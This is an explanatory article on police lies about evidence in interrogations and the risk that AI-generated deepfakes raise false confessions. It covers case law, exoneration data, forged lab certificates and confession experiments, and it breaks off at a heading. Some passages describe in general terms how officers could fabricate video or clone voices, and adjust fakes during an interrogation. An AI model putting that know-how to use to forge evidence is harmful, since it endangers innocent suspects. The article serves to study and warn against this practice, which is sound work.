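# AI-fabricated evidence in police interrogation and the risk of false confessions and false memories

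## Police lies about evidence and the kinds of false confession

A false confession is an admission of guilt by someone who did not commit the crime. Police in the United States may generally lie to suspects about the evidence against them, and psychologists count those lies among the reasons innocent people confess. Detectives can now, in principle, use generative AI (software that produces new images, sound, video or text on request) to fabricate footage of a suspect and play it, rather than only claim that such footage exists.

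In an invented case, a detective questions Daniel, 22, about a fire that destroyed a neighbour's garage. Daniel had nothing to do with it. The detective first mentions that the shop across the road has a camera and that a colleague has gone to collect the recording. This is a bluff, a claim that evidence exists and may yet prove guilt, without a claim that it already does. Daniel may even be glad to hear it, since a real recording would clear him. An hour later the detective says that the footage has arrived and shows Daniel, which is a spoken lie. He then produces a report on a laboratory's letterhead that matches Daniel's fingerprints to a petrol can. No laboratory wrote the report, so it is a forged object. Finally, he plays a video of Daniel carrying the can up the drive, which somebody at the station made with an AI tool and Daniel's booking photo. The video is a synthetic recording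 and, because it depicts a real person, a deepfake.

A false-evidence ploy is any claim by an interrogator to hold incriminating evidence that does not exist, whether or not the interrogator shows the suspect anything to support it. The spoken lie, the lab report and the video are all false-evidence ploys. The bluff is not one, because the detective has not yet claimed to have any evidence against Daniel. Forged evidence is a false document, recording, picture or object made by any technique to be shown to a suspect. Synthetic evidence is forged evidence made or altered with generative AI.

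The video may be more likely than the bluff, the spoken lie or the lab report to make Daniel confess falsely, or to make him believe or remember that he set the fire. No published experiment appears to have shown AI-generated evidence to people accused of wrongdoing, so any answer has to rely on studies of spoken lies, older doctored photographs and videos, and deepfakes about other subjects. Intuition is weak evidence here, but it suggests that the video is riskier. When the detective only talks, Daniel can think that the detective is lying or that the camera caught somebody else. When he sees a lab report, he can think that the lab mixed up its samples. A clear video of his own face leaves him with two explanations, that the police faked it or that he did it and cannot remember.

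### Accusatorial interrogation

Detectives who confront a suspect in this way are usually practising accusatorial interrogation, which assumes the suspect is guilty and aims for a confession. Until the 1930s, American police routinely used the "third degree", which included beatings, isolation and sleep deprivation. In *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936), the Supreme Court threw out the convictions of three Black defendants whose confessions officers had beaten out of them, and departments moved towards psychological pressure. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a review of the field by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025), covers this history.

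The best-known version is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s and which hundreds of thousands of investigators have since learned. It begins with a preliminary interview in which the investigator asks 15 to 20 questions and watches for supposed signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away. Kassin and colleagues report that research does not support this way of sorting liars from truth-tellers. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows. The investigator first flatly asserts that the suspect is guilty, then cuts off denials and presents incriminating evidence, which may be false. Later, the investigator offers sympathy and excuses, then asks a question with two answers, both of them admissions. Daniel might be asked, "Did you want to hurt somebody, or did it just get out of hand?"

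Psychologists divide these tactics into maximisation, which makes the consequences of denial seem worse, and minimisation, which uses moral excuses and hints of leniency to make the consequences of confessing seem milder. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) defines maximisation to include refusing to accept denials, exaggerating how serious the situation is, and exaggerating or fabricating evidence. False evidence is meant to make denial look pointless. Police rarely use it alone, and the detective who shows a suspect a fabricated video usually also offers an excuse or hints at leniency.

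The investigator decides that a suspect is guilty before presenting the evidence, so a wrong guess in the preliminary interview puts an innocent person like Daniel through a procedure designed to break down guilty people's resistance. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, treats this misclassification as the first of the errors that lead to a false confession.

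Police in Britain and several other countries instead use information-gathering interviews as standard. The interviewer asks for the person's account using open questions and real evidence, and does not presume guilt. Even in the United States, the large training firm Wicklander-Zulawski stopped teaching the Reid technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

### Why innocent people confess, and what they believe afterwards

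The psychologist Hugo Münsterberg wrote about "untrue confessions" in 1908. In 1985 Saul Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman divided false confessions into three types, and Gudjonsson judges that this division has survived several attempts to refine it.

In a voluntary false confession, an innocent person confesses without pressure from the police, so lies about evidence play no part. About 200 people did this after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932. A more ordinary motive is to protect someone else. In one study that Kassin and colleagues cite, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, and about half of those said they had done it for this reason.

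In a compliant false confession, a person who knows they are innocent confesses to end the pressure or to gain something, which can be as small as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In the Central Park jogger case of 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations and immediately retracted their confessions. Juries still convicted them, and their exoneration took 13 years.

In an internalised false confession, an innocent person comes to believe, at least for a time, that they committed the crime. Gudjonsson and the psychiatrist James MacKeith proposed in 1982 that this happens when people stop trusting their own memory and rely on what others tell them. In Nebraska, police told four innocent suspects in a murder case that the evidence implicated them, and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories of the killing. All four confessed. When DNA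 cleared them 20 years later, two still had vivid "memories" of the murder.

In this last type, a suspect may only accept that an event happened (a false belief) or may also seem to recall it (a false memory). Michael Crowe was 14 when someone stabbed his sister to death in her bed. Police confronted him with false evidence over a series of interrogations, and he came to believe he had killed her but did not seem to remember doing it. "I'm not sure how I did it," he told them. "All I know is I did it." Prosecutors dropped the charges after police found the sister's blood on a local drifter's clothing.

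Peter Reilly was 18 in 1973, when he found his mother beaten to death. Interrogators told him that he had failed a polygraph test and that the test was infallible. At first he said only that the test was giving him doubts. Some hours later he was inferring his guilt from the evidence, as an outsider would, and said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still he described slashing her throat with a razor. Psychologists call this last step confabulation, which means describing invented details of an event that did not happen, with no intent to deceive.

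A forged recording could do harm in two ways. Daniel might know the clip is fake and sign anyway because he is thinking about what a jury would make of it, in which case his memory would be intact and his confession compliant. Or he might start to doubt his memory because of the three beers he had that night. A spoken lie could have either effect, but a video gives him pictures as well as a claim to believe, and it seems at least plausible that pictures help move a person from Crowe's position to Reilly's.

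These cases show that innocent people can end up in such a state, but they are poor evidence of what caused it. Gudjonsson compares an average of 16.3 hours of questioning in one collection of proven false confessions with the 1.6 to 4.2 hours that American officers estimated for interrogations in general. When detectives lie to a teenager for most of a day, the case history alone cannot separate the effect of the lie from that of the long questioning.

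### What exoneration registries can and cannot count

Most figures on false confessions come from registries of exonerations, which collect cases where a court or another authority cleared a convicted person, usually after new evidence appeared. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) puts the current American total at 3,797 exonerations since 1989, of which 482 (12.7%) involved a false confession. The share varies a little from year to year, and the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 22 false confessions among 147 exonerations in 2024 (15%). For England and Wales, Toglia and colleagues report that confession evidence contributed to 76 of 420 overturned convictions (18%).

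The continental figure is much higher. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) found false confessions in 51 (35.4%) of the 144 cases listed in May 2026 by the European Registry of Exonerations, which covers 20 countries and excludes the United Kingdom. False confession was the most common factor in the European data, but in the American data it is the least common of the six that the registry tracks.

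The two registries are too different to show that European police extract false confessions nearly three times as often as American police. All the founders of the European registry specialise in false confessions, as Schneider and colleagues point out, and may have known of more such cases. They also had to work from public sources, which favour notorious crimes. More than half of the European cases are homicides or attempted homicides, whereas murder makes up about 37% of the American ones. False confessions are concentrated in homicide cases, and Kassin and colleagues put their share of American homicide cases at 23%. The American total also contains large batches of drug convictions that collapsed when police corruption came to light, including 99 from Chicago's Cook County in 2022 alone, and officers who plant drugs have little need for a confession. De Beuf and Otgaar (2026), in *Convicting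 the Innocent in Belgium*, also warn against direct comparison because the registries differ in their definitions and in which factors they code.

The bigger limitation is that none of these percentages is a rate per interrogation. Calculating that rate would require the number of false confessions and the number of interrogations. Registries don't record the second, and they undercount the first by an unknown amount. They leave out people whose innocence came to light before trial and people who confessed in military or shop-security settings. They also miss most of those who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, since a plea heads off further scrutiny, and anyone still in prison on an unexposed false confession. False confessions are hard to expose because they tend to look convincing. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University now lists 455 American exonerations by DNA,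 more than 100 of which involved false confessions. Nearly all of those confessions contained details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known.

Richard Leo, one of Kassin's co-authors, told A&E Crime + Investigation that no government database exists from which anyone could randomly sample interrogations to find how many end in confessions and how many of those confessions are false. The 12.7% figure is a share of discovered errors, so it doesn't show how often interrogations produce false confessions.

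Gudjonsson reports that about 20% of Icelandic prisoners and 33.4% of Scottish prisoners said they had at some time made a false confession. Among 2,726 pupils in seven European countries whom police had questioned at a station, 13.8% said the same. The pupils' figure comes closest to a rate of false confession because it covers only people who were questioned. But it counts people, not interrogations, and it includes those who were covering for a friend. Nobody checked whether the confessions were false.

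These totals also fall short on the question about Daniel, because none of them separates confessions that followed a false-evidence ploy from the rest, let alone spoken ploys from forged ones. Even if one did, it might show only a correlation, as De Beuf and Otgaar caution about most factors common in exoneration cases. Showing that a factor causes wrongful convictions requires a comparison with cases that ended correctly. Much of the argument over forged evidence rests on experiments because they can make that kind of comparison.

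### Three views of the forged recording

Some people would say that a fabricated video is only another police lie. This view extends the position American courts have usually taken since *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), in which the Supreme Court let stand a confession that followed a police lie about an accomplice's statement. If lying about a recording does not overcome a suspect's will, they would argue, then producing one merely illustrates the lie. This argument relies on an old assumption that innocent people, who know the truth, will not confess no matter what evidence the police present.

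Others hold that forged or synthetic evidence is different in kind. The legal scholar Wayne Logan, who regards police use of deepfakes as inevitable, argues this most directly in *Deepfakes in Interrogations*. Logan argues that deepfakes are more realistic than any earlier forgery, that ordinary people cannot spot them but wrongly think they can, and that many people believe the police are not allowed to lie about evidence, much less make it up. A suspect who believed this would lose one of Daniel's two explanations for the video. Some courts have drawn a similar but broader line, between talking about evidence and fabricating any physical piece of it.

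A third view is that the main problem is police lying about evidence, and the medium matters less. Kassin and colleagues recommend banning the presentation of false evidence, and Catlin and colleagues would go further and prohibit all accusatorial methods. Someone can hold this view and still be especially worried about deepfakes, and Logan is also sympathetic to a general ban.

People who think a forgery is just another lie and people who think every lie is dangerous may both expect the video to add little to Daniel's risk. They disagree about how great that risk already was when the detective merely claimed to have footage. The claim that forgeries are different in kind requires a difference in results between people in an experiment who only hear that evidence exists (the told condition) and people who also see or hear the fake (the shown condition). Singling out deepfakes requires a second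 difference, between AI-made fakes and older kinds. The answer could also depend on the outcome measured, because seeing a fake might have little effect on whether people sign a confession but a considerable effect on what they remember.

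## Forged evidence shown to suspects and what generative AI changes

American detectives were showing suspects forged documents well before anyone could generate a video on request. The best-documented recent practice comes from Virginia Beach, where police used forged documents on real suspects much as the detective used the laboratory report on Daniel.

### The Virginia Beach certificates

On at least five occasions between March 2016 and February 2020, police officers in Virginia Beach used forged lab reports in interrogations to get confessions or cooperation. The officers had made them to look like certificates of analysis, the documents in which the state's Department of Forensic Science reports its results. Virginia's attorney general, Mark Herring, announced this in January 2022. Most of the forgeries claimed that the laboratory had linked the suspect's DNA to a crime. They had the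 department's seal, letterhead and contact details, and two also had the signature of an employee who did not exist.

One of the five ended up in court, and Doucette's *Outgoing AG says VBPD used phony documents to get confessions* traces it through the court records. In January 2020 a man was held in the city jail, accused of a sex crime against a child in his family. The fake certificate, dated 27 January, appeared to connect him to the child by DNA, and officers asked him to explain it in an interview. A copy then reached the prosecutors, who believed it was real. In May they told the court they meant to use it as evidence, and in July it came up at a bond hearing, where a judge decides whether a defendant may await trial at home.

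On 22 September the prosecutor, Paula Bruns, learned from the police that the certificate was a ruse, and wrote to the court and the defence. Two days later Judge Deborah Bryan signed an order recording that the court had believed the certificate was genuine at every earlier bond hearing. The man got a new hearing and a $10,000 bond, and he left jail in early October after more than eight months. The order listed the forgery among the changed circumstances that justified the new hearing, but it is unclear whether he would have got out sooner without it. Herring's office said that the forgery had been presented to a court as evidence. A spokesperson for the prosecutors told Doucette that it was in the court file but had not been entered into evidence at the hearing.

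The wider practice came to light separately in April 2021. According to the local public radio station WHRO, a prosecutor asked the state laboratory for a certified copy of one of the documents, and the laboratory replied that it had never made it. It isn't clear whether this was the certificate from the 2020 case. State officials told the police chief, Paul Neudigate, who by the department's account banned "inauthentic replica documents" two days after hearing of them. This was seven months after a judge had written that the city's police had fabricated a laboratory report.

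The police then reviewed 9,600 investigative cases and found the five, or about one in 1,900. The state inquiry found no reason to think that the practice went further. This is some evidence that the tactic was rare, but a review of files can only find forgeries that somebody kept. If an officer showed a suspect a fake certificate and then shredded it, the reviewers would have little to find unless a recording of the interview survived.

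The Virginia Beach police department said that the technique was legal and that courts had found it constitutional, but that it was not in keeping with what the community expected. ABA Journal's *Local police used fake DNA reports in bid to win confessions* cites the basis for that defence, a 1997 Virginia appeals decision that upheld a murder conviction after police had shown the suspect fake fingerprint and DNA reports. Herring called the technique only "potentially unconstitutional". Chris Leibig, a defence lawyer who plainly disliked it, agreed that courts in Virginia and elsewhere treat a forged document as one factor in deciding whether a confession was voluntary, although a Florida appeals court has taken a much harder line.

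The city council approved an agreement with Herring's office on 11 January 2022. It required the police department to issue a standing order against the forgeries, have every detective sign for it, and provide training on it. The department also had to investigate any new allegation and report its findings to the state within five days of finishing. Herring's office agreed to notify the people whom officers had interrogated using the forgeries. The agreement would last at least two years, and the state could enforce it in court. It contained no admission of illegality and, as WHRO pointed out, nothing about disciplining the officers involved. The department had to tell the attorney general, but not the public, about any future forgery.

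The order itself is narrower than it first looks. As Doucette quotes it, it forbids ruses that copy, alter or use a certificate, letterhead or format "belonging to an agency outside the Virginia Beach Police Department". Its target is the theft of another agency's good name, which was also a large part of Herring's complaint. A video of a suspect that somebody made at the station, with nobody's letterhead on it, would seem to fall outside that wording. (Virginia later passed a law on forged documents in interrogations.)

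The case provides little evidence of how forgeries affect the people shown them, because Herring did not say in his announcement how many of the five confessed and did not identify any of them as innocent. It does show that ordinary detectives will forge evidence when they believe the law allows it, and that a forgery made to fool a suspect can also fool a prosecutor and a judge.

### What a forger needs

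The certificates also show that AI adds little to the forging of paperwork, which is already easy. An officer who wants a fake laboratory report needs a real one to copy, a scanner and a word processor. Police departments receive real reports all the time, and the copy doesn't have to be very good because most suspects have never seen one. A chatbot could draft the technical wording and an image tool could imitate the letterhead, but they would save perhaps an hour.

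A photograph of Daniel on his neighbour's drive is harder to forge. An editor working by hand needs a picture of Daniel in a suitable pose, and then has to match the light and perspective, add a shadow, and hide the joins. Meinen, Schomäcker and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in Criminal Investigations*, call such handmade forgeries "cheapfakes" and note that they often took significant effort. A booking photo is almost useless for this because it shows the face square to the camera under flat light. An image model can use the same photo and a one-sentence description to render the face from another angle, lit by a streetlight. It generates the details missing from the photo, which may be wrong but usually look right to someone who doesn't know Daniel. The police already have photographs of the real drive, which can supply the background.

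Hand editing is more limited with sound, because an editor can cut and rearrange words that Daniel has spoken but can't easily make him say new ones. Voice conversion turns one person's speech into another person's voice, so an officer could speak the words and the recording would sound like Daniel. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) did this to the presenter of an educational video. They trained a freely available program on a little over 14 minutes of recorded sentences, then used it to convert the original narration to the new voice. Commercial services now advertise clones from a minute or so of speech, for a few dollars a month. A detective who records interviews can collect that much audio of a suspect in a morning.

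A detective who falsely tells a suspect that an accomplice has confessed, as in *Frazier v. Cupp*, could now also clone the accomplice's voice from a recorded interview and play the suspect a fake confession. This may be more dangerous than a fake of the suspect himself, since Daniel can at least compare a video of his own actions with his memory of that night, but he has no memory of what a friend said in another room.

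Video used to be the most expensive evidence to fake because it meant filming a lookalike from a distance or paying for visual effects, and neither makes sense for a case like a garage fire. Wegmann and colleagues needed one small portrait, 256 pixels on each side, and a close-up recording of their presenter's face. Software made the portrait copy the presenter's expressions, and they pasted the moving face back over the original footage. The body, background and everything else came from the real recording, so a forger using this method needs suitable footage. Newer tools can generate the whole scene without such footage, from a still picture and a written description. Body-camera footage would show how the suspect moves and what he was wearing when officers met him, which a booking photo doesn't.

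Meinen and colleagues write that a deepfake's realism depends on factors including the quality and quantity of source data, the computing hardware, and expertise in machine learning. They also argue that police are in one respect worse placed than criminals, because data protection and transparency law limits what public agencies may do, while anyone else can use a user-friendly tool. That argument comes from Germany and applies less in an American interrogation room, where the police already hold the suspect's photograph and recorded voice. They leave open how easily non-experts can make convincing deepfakes with public tools. Any detective could probably make a grainy clip of a few seconds, but a long, sharp one is more doubtful, and nobody seems to have tested this with detectives.

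AI also lets a forger respond to a suspect's objections within a single interrogation, which older methods did not allow. Daniel's detective waited an hour before the footage "arrived." That is little time to edit video by hand, but it may now be enough to generate a short clip, check it, and generate it again. If Daniel objects that he doesn't own a red jacket, the detective can leave the room and come back with "another camera angle" in which the jacket is blue.

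A forger can also choose what kind of recording to imitate. A dark, unclear picture and missing sound hide the errors that generated video tends to contain, and people expect both in night footage from a shop's security camera.

### How well people spot the fakes

Recent evidence on still pictures of faces supports Logan's claim that ordinary people cannot spot deepfakes. *Remembering the Unreal* (Atzeni, Santirocchi and colleagues, 2026) found, across three studies with 198 participants in total, that people failed to tell real faces from AI-made ones. The AI-made faces looked more human to participants, but they remembered those faces less well afterwards. This is a conference poster from May 2026, and its abstract gives no accuracy rates, so it is unclear how close to guessing participants were.

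The evidence on video is more mixed. Wegmann and colleagues ran three preregistered online experiments with American adults, and the third tested deepfakes. In that experiment, 365 people each watched one version of a seven-minute talk about viruses by an unknown presenter, either the real recording or one with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice, or both. The researchers then asked them whether they thought the video had been digitally altered.

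| Version of the video | Thought it altered | Didn't know | Thought it unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recording | 14% | 39% | 47% |
| Synthetic voice | 32% | 38% | 30% |
| Synthetic face | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Synthetic face and voice | 54% | 28% | 18% |

These viewers could detect fakes to some extent, since a fully synthetic presenter raised suspicion from 14% to 54%. But nearly half of those who watched the fully synthetic version failed to identify it as fake, and more than half of those who watched the real recording were unsure or wrong about it. Of the three fakes, the cloned voice alone attracted the least suspicion. That fits the worry about faked recordings of an accomplice, since an audio clip has no facial flaws to reveal that it is fake.

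The same group measured how visible flaws affect a video's credibility, defined as the average of viewers' ratings of its accuracy, authenticity and believability on a scale from 1 to 7. The real recording scored 6.18 and the fully synthetic one 5.64. Replacing only the face or only the voice made no statistically reliable difference. In the first experiment, which used no AI, the researchers laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over itself, and credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 among 333 viewers. About three-quarters of the people who saw the overlaid version thought the video had been altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the clean one.

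The second experiment tested three flawed versions of the video, one with a weaker ghost image, one with an echo on the voice, and one with sound that ran a full second behind the lips. Only 41% of the people who watched the badly synchronised version said it had been altered, and another 37% didn't know. The ghosted and badly synchronised versions did not score reliably below the untouched video for credibility, although both scored below the version with the echo. Across all three experiments, people who suspected alteration tended to give lower ratings, and the link was strongest with the deepfakes (a correlation of −0.40). Flaws lowered a video's credibility by about half a point on a seven-point scale, which left the fake well within the believable range.

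It is uncertain how far this applies to interrogations, and the considerations point in different directions. Wegmann and colleagues published in 2026 but collected their data in 2023 with that year's tools, and developers have since worked to remove the flaws that viewers noticed. A repeat with current tools would probably find fewer than 54% raising the alarm. The subject matter also probably made the fakes look more credible than they would elsewhere. A talk about measles can be accurate even if the presenter's face has been altered, so a suspicious viewer can still rate it highly, whereas a video of Daniel carrying a petrol can is worthless as evidence once he suspects that it is fake.

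Unlike the participants, Daniel also knows that he wasn't there, and he may notice that the man on the screen has the wrong shoes. But he is watching in a police station, with an officer beside him vouching for the recording, and most people know that they look and sound strange to themselves in recordings. He may therefore dismiss small flaws that would have made a stranger suspicious. If the footage is grainy, he may not expect it to look right in the first place. Wegmann and colleagues think that flaws reduce credibility partly by breaking expectations about how recorded video looks. If so, a poor picture from a cheap security camera should do very little to make a forgery less credible.

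All of this concerns whether people notice a fake on their own. The effect of warning them in advance that fakes exist, or that this one might be fake, is a separate question.

### Whether police have shown AI-made evidence to a suspect

There is no confirmed case of police using AI to deceive a suspect during interrogation. Brickey (2026), in *Police And AI*, published in the winter of 2026 in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, wrote that there were no public reports of the practice and urged state legislatures to ban it before it starts. Nothing that has come to light since then appears to change this, although several allegations made in 2026 about police and AI are easy to mistake for such a case.

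The most serious case comes from Derbyshire, in the English Midlands. In June the force announced a criminal investigation into an officer over "the alleged use of AI systems" to create evidential material in a number of cases. The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, the English crime of interfering with how a case is decided. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) noted that the force had not disclosed the officer's name or role or described the suspected misconduct. The details that have circulated come from unnamed sources, who allege in Irish Legal News' *England* that a detective used a chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and prompted it for material that would make a charge more likely. The detective had worked on rape investigations, and the authorities are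 reviewing a number of rape convictions.

If the allegations are true, the officer meant to influence prosecutors and judges. None of the reports describes anyone showing AI-made material to a suspect during questioning, so the documents would not count as forged evidence in the sense that matters for Daniel. The allegations are also unproven, and there had been no arrests or charges when the story broke. *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (Cedar News, 2026) reported that the matter was still under investigation on 22 October, citing a *Financial Times* report that the force had suspended the officer. Cedar News is a small outlet that summarises other people's reporting, but no later report seems to contradict it.

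*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes a later, very similar case, the appeal of Jerome Gibson. He had been sentenced to 44 months for offences including wounding and threatening with a knife, after a hearing at which the prosecution relied on a victim's personal statement. A police officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and asked for the most impactful statement possible. The officer's instructions quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for text that would meet its higher harm category, and said the aim was to make a judge "weep when reading". In its judgment of 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement that way.

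Gibson still lost on this point. The sentencing judge had recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only two facts in it, that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had given both in interview. The officer is off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases. This sounds closely similar to Derbyshire, but Dolan and Hill do not name the force.

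*Gibson* is better evidence than any laboratory study of how much skill it takes to produce a fake with generative AI, at least for text. The officer typed a few sentences into an office program and got a usable false statement attributed to a real victim. The judge recognized the fake by its style, but a suspect under interrogation has less practice than a judge at reading witness statements and far more reason to panic.

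A second Derbyshire inquiry appears to concern a different officer. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective is alleged to have used Copilot to formulate policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations between May 2025 and June 2026, and to have entered sensitive case information into it. The watchdog has made no finding. Derbyshire had approved Copilot for drafting and summarising in May 2025, on condition that officers kept operational and personal data out of it. PoliceAI, the national body overseeing police use of AI, has asked some forces to stop using AI to prepare court documents until safeguards exist.

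In 2025, police in the US state of Maine publicly posted photographs of a drug seizure that someone had altered with generative AI, Wilkins writes in *Cop Accused of Using AI to Fake Evidence*. There is no sign that anyone showed them to a suspect.

The closest thing to an open proposal for police deepfakes concerns infiltrating criminal networks. Meinen and colleagues, who include a member of a German cybercrime prosecution unit, discuss whether investigators could do this with real-time clones of a person's voice or face instead of undercover agents. They conclude that German law does not allow it at present, because the police would need one specific legal basis for the whole procedure and have none. They also raise a problem that applies equally to interrogation, which is that jurors who know police deceive suspects with fake recordings may have less trust in the recordings police bring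 to court as evidence.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that police have never shown a suspect AI-fabricated evidence. Virginia Beach police used forged laboratory certificates for four years, and the request that exposed the practice came more than a year after the last known use. That request was possible because a forged certificate names a laboratory, and anyone can ask the laboratory whether it issued the document. A fake clip supposedly from a shop's camera identifies a shop at most, and a detective can play it on a tablet without putting a copy in the file. A defence lawyer who heard about the clip could ask for the original footage, and a recording of the interrogation might show the clip. But few people have any reason to check once a suspect has confessed and pleaded guilty.

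## How lies about evidence lead innocent people to sign confessions

Daniel knows that he didn't set fire to the garage. If he confesses anyway, it is most likely because signing has come to seem better than continuing to deny it. To make this kind of false confession, called a compliant false confession, he only has to be wrong about the consequences of each choice.

### Why signing can look sensible

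Detectives who use accusatorial methods want a suspect to think that denial is pointless. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found that his parents had been attacked at home and phoned for help. Detectives accused him of the attack for hours, and he kept denying it. According to Kassin and colleagues, the lead detective then said that Tankleff's father had regained consciousness in hospital and named him as the attacker. In fact, the father was still in a coma and died soon afterwards. Tankleff broke down and confessed, and he was exonerated 18 years later.

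People also tend to give more weight to immediate consequences than to later ones, especially when they are young or under stress. If Daniel signs, the interrogation ends within minutes, while a trial is months away and may never happen.

An example with invented numbers shows how a lie and a bluff could both lead a suspect to sign a confession. Suppose Daniel expects six years in prison if a jury convicts him after he denies the crime, and three if it convicts him after he confesses, because the detective has hinted at leniency. His expected prison time for each choice is the sentence multiplied by his guess at the chance of conviction.

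| What Daniel has heard | If he keeps denying | If he signs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about evidence | 20% of 6 years = 1.2 years | 95% of 3 years = 2.85 years |
| Spoken lie: the footage shows him | 95% of 6 years = 5.7 years | 100% of 3 years = 3 years |
| Bluff: a colleague is collecting the footage | 5% of 6 years = 0.3 years | 5% of 3 years = 0.15 years |

Nobody does this calculation in an interrogation room, but it shows two different reasons an innocent person might sign a false confession. After the lie, Daniel signs because he thinks he has already lost. Without the hint of leniency, he would be comparing 5.7 years with 6, which are so close that tiredness could decide it. After the bluff, he thinks the recording will clear him whatever he says, so he barely considers prison and signs to go home.

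The suspect in the bluff row wrongly assumes that a confession will do no harm once the real evidence arrives. Jeffrey Deskovic confessed during a six-hour interrogation after police told him, truthfully, that they had collected DNA from the scene of a rape and murder and would test it. "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end," he said later. The test excluded him, but prosecutors tried him anyway, a jury convicted him, and he spent 16 years in prison.

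Saul Kassin calls this trust the phenomenology of innocence, a naive faith that being innocent will protect you. In *On the Psychology of Confessions*, he argued that it puts innocent people at risk at several points, starting with the decision to talk to the police. American police must warn suspects in custody of their rights to silence and to a lawyer, and at least four in five suspects waive those rights. In one mock-crime experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 81% of the innocent participants waived their rights, compared with 36% of the guilty ones. Most of the innocent ones explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

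Innocent people also seem to start out calmer than guilty people. In several experiments, they had a weaker physical stress reaction when an experimenter first accused them of cheating. But in a study of 154 students that Catlin and colleagues summarise, innocent students who faced false evidence had the strongest reaction of any group. Daniel might go through the same change within an hour. While the detective is bluffing, Daniel can hope that the shop's camera will clear him, but he loses that hope once the detective claims to have the footage and uses it as the main evidence against him.

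The lie works only if the suspect doesn't think the police would invent evidence. Detectives told Roman Zadorov, a Ukrainian immigrant in Israel whom they suspected of murdering a girl, that her blood was on his toolbox and clothes. That night he asked his cellmate, an undercover detective, whether police could make up evidence. The cellmate said they wouldn't, and added, "This isn't Russia!" Zadorov confessed, apparently confused because he had no memory of the crime. An Israeli court has since overturned his conviction.

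### The computer crash

Cases like these can't show how many people would have confessed without the lie. Psychologists therefore accuse volunteers of something they didn't do, lie to a random half of them about the evidence, and count how many in each group sign a confession.

Kassin and Kiechel (1996) ran the first experiment of this kind, reported in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*. They told 79 students that they were taking part in a test of reaction time. Each student typed letters, at either 43 or 67 a minute, that were read aloud by a second student who secretly worked for the researchers. The experimenter had warned everyone not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The researchers had programmed the computer to crash anyway, and when it did, the experimenter accused the typist of hitting the key.

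All the students were innocent, and all denied hitting the key at first. In some sessions the confederate then said she had seen the student hit it, and in others that she hadn't seen what happened. The experimenter asked the student once or twice to sign a confession. Every fast typist with a false witness signed, compared with 35% of slow typists with no witness against them. Across both speeds, the false witness raised the signing rate from 48% to 94%, and some students also came to believe they had hit the key.

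Other researchers have repeated the result when confessing would cost the student money, and found that 12- to 16-year-olds were more likely to sign than adults. Kassin and colleagues also cite a version in which participants who were kept awake all night were more likely to sign in the morning.

The weakness of the method is that a fast typist can't be sure which keys she touched, and more than a third of the slow typists signed with no witness at all. Daniel would almost certainly know whether he had carried a petrol can up a drive. Cole and colleagues tested an accusation of something people would notice doing. They accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, and a false eyewitness claimed to have seen some of them do it. None of the students confessed, with or without the witness. Catlin and colleagues include the study in their review.

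Blair (2004) found a similar result in another version of the computer experiment. Students were told not to press Control, Alt and Delete at the same time. After the crash, some heard that a remote server had monitored their typing and showed that they had pressed the keys, and some heard a mixture of excuses and warnings. Neither tactic changed how many students signed a confession. The lie may have had no effect because it is easier to believe that you brushed one key than that you hit three together. This is a guess, though, and the study may have missed a real effect.

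### The cheating experiment

In *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005) designed an experiment in which students were accused of something they could not have done by accident. They recruited 330 undergraduates, supposedly for a study of decision making, and paired each with a confederate in a small, bare, windowless room. The pair were told to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In half of the sessions, the confederate asked for help with an individual problem, and students who gave her an answer broke the rules. In the other half, she did not ask for help.

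An experimenter who didn't know whether the student was guilty then came back alone. He said that the two students had given the same wrong answer, that the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating, and that the student should sign a statement admitting to sharing answers. If the student refused, he repeated the script up to three more times. With some students he minimised the offence, offering sympathy and excuses. He offered others a deal in which signing would settle the matter, though they would have to come back for another session without credit, while refusing would bring in the professor.

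| Tactic | Guilty students who signed | Innocent students who signed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

The ratio in the last column, called diagnosticity, measures how strongly a confession indicates guilt. If half the accused students were guilty, about one confession in nine would be false when the experimenter used neither tactic, and about one in three when he used both. Both tactics got more guilty people to sign, but they also made a confession weaker evidence of guilt.

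The experiment included a small lie about evidence, although it wasn't designed to test such lies. The experimenter told every student that the two wrong answers matched, which was presumably untrue for most of the innocent ones. Even the 6% who signed when he used neither tactic had therefore heard a false claim about evidence. Control groups in some later cheating studies also heard such a claim, so comparisons with them may understate the harm of lying about evidence.

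### Testing the bluff

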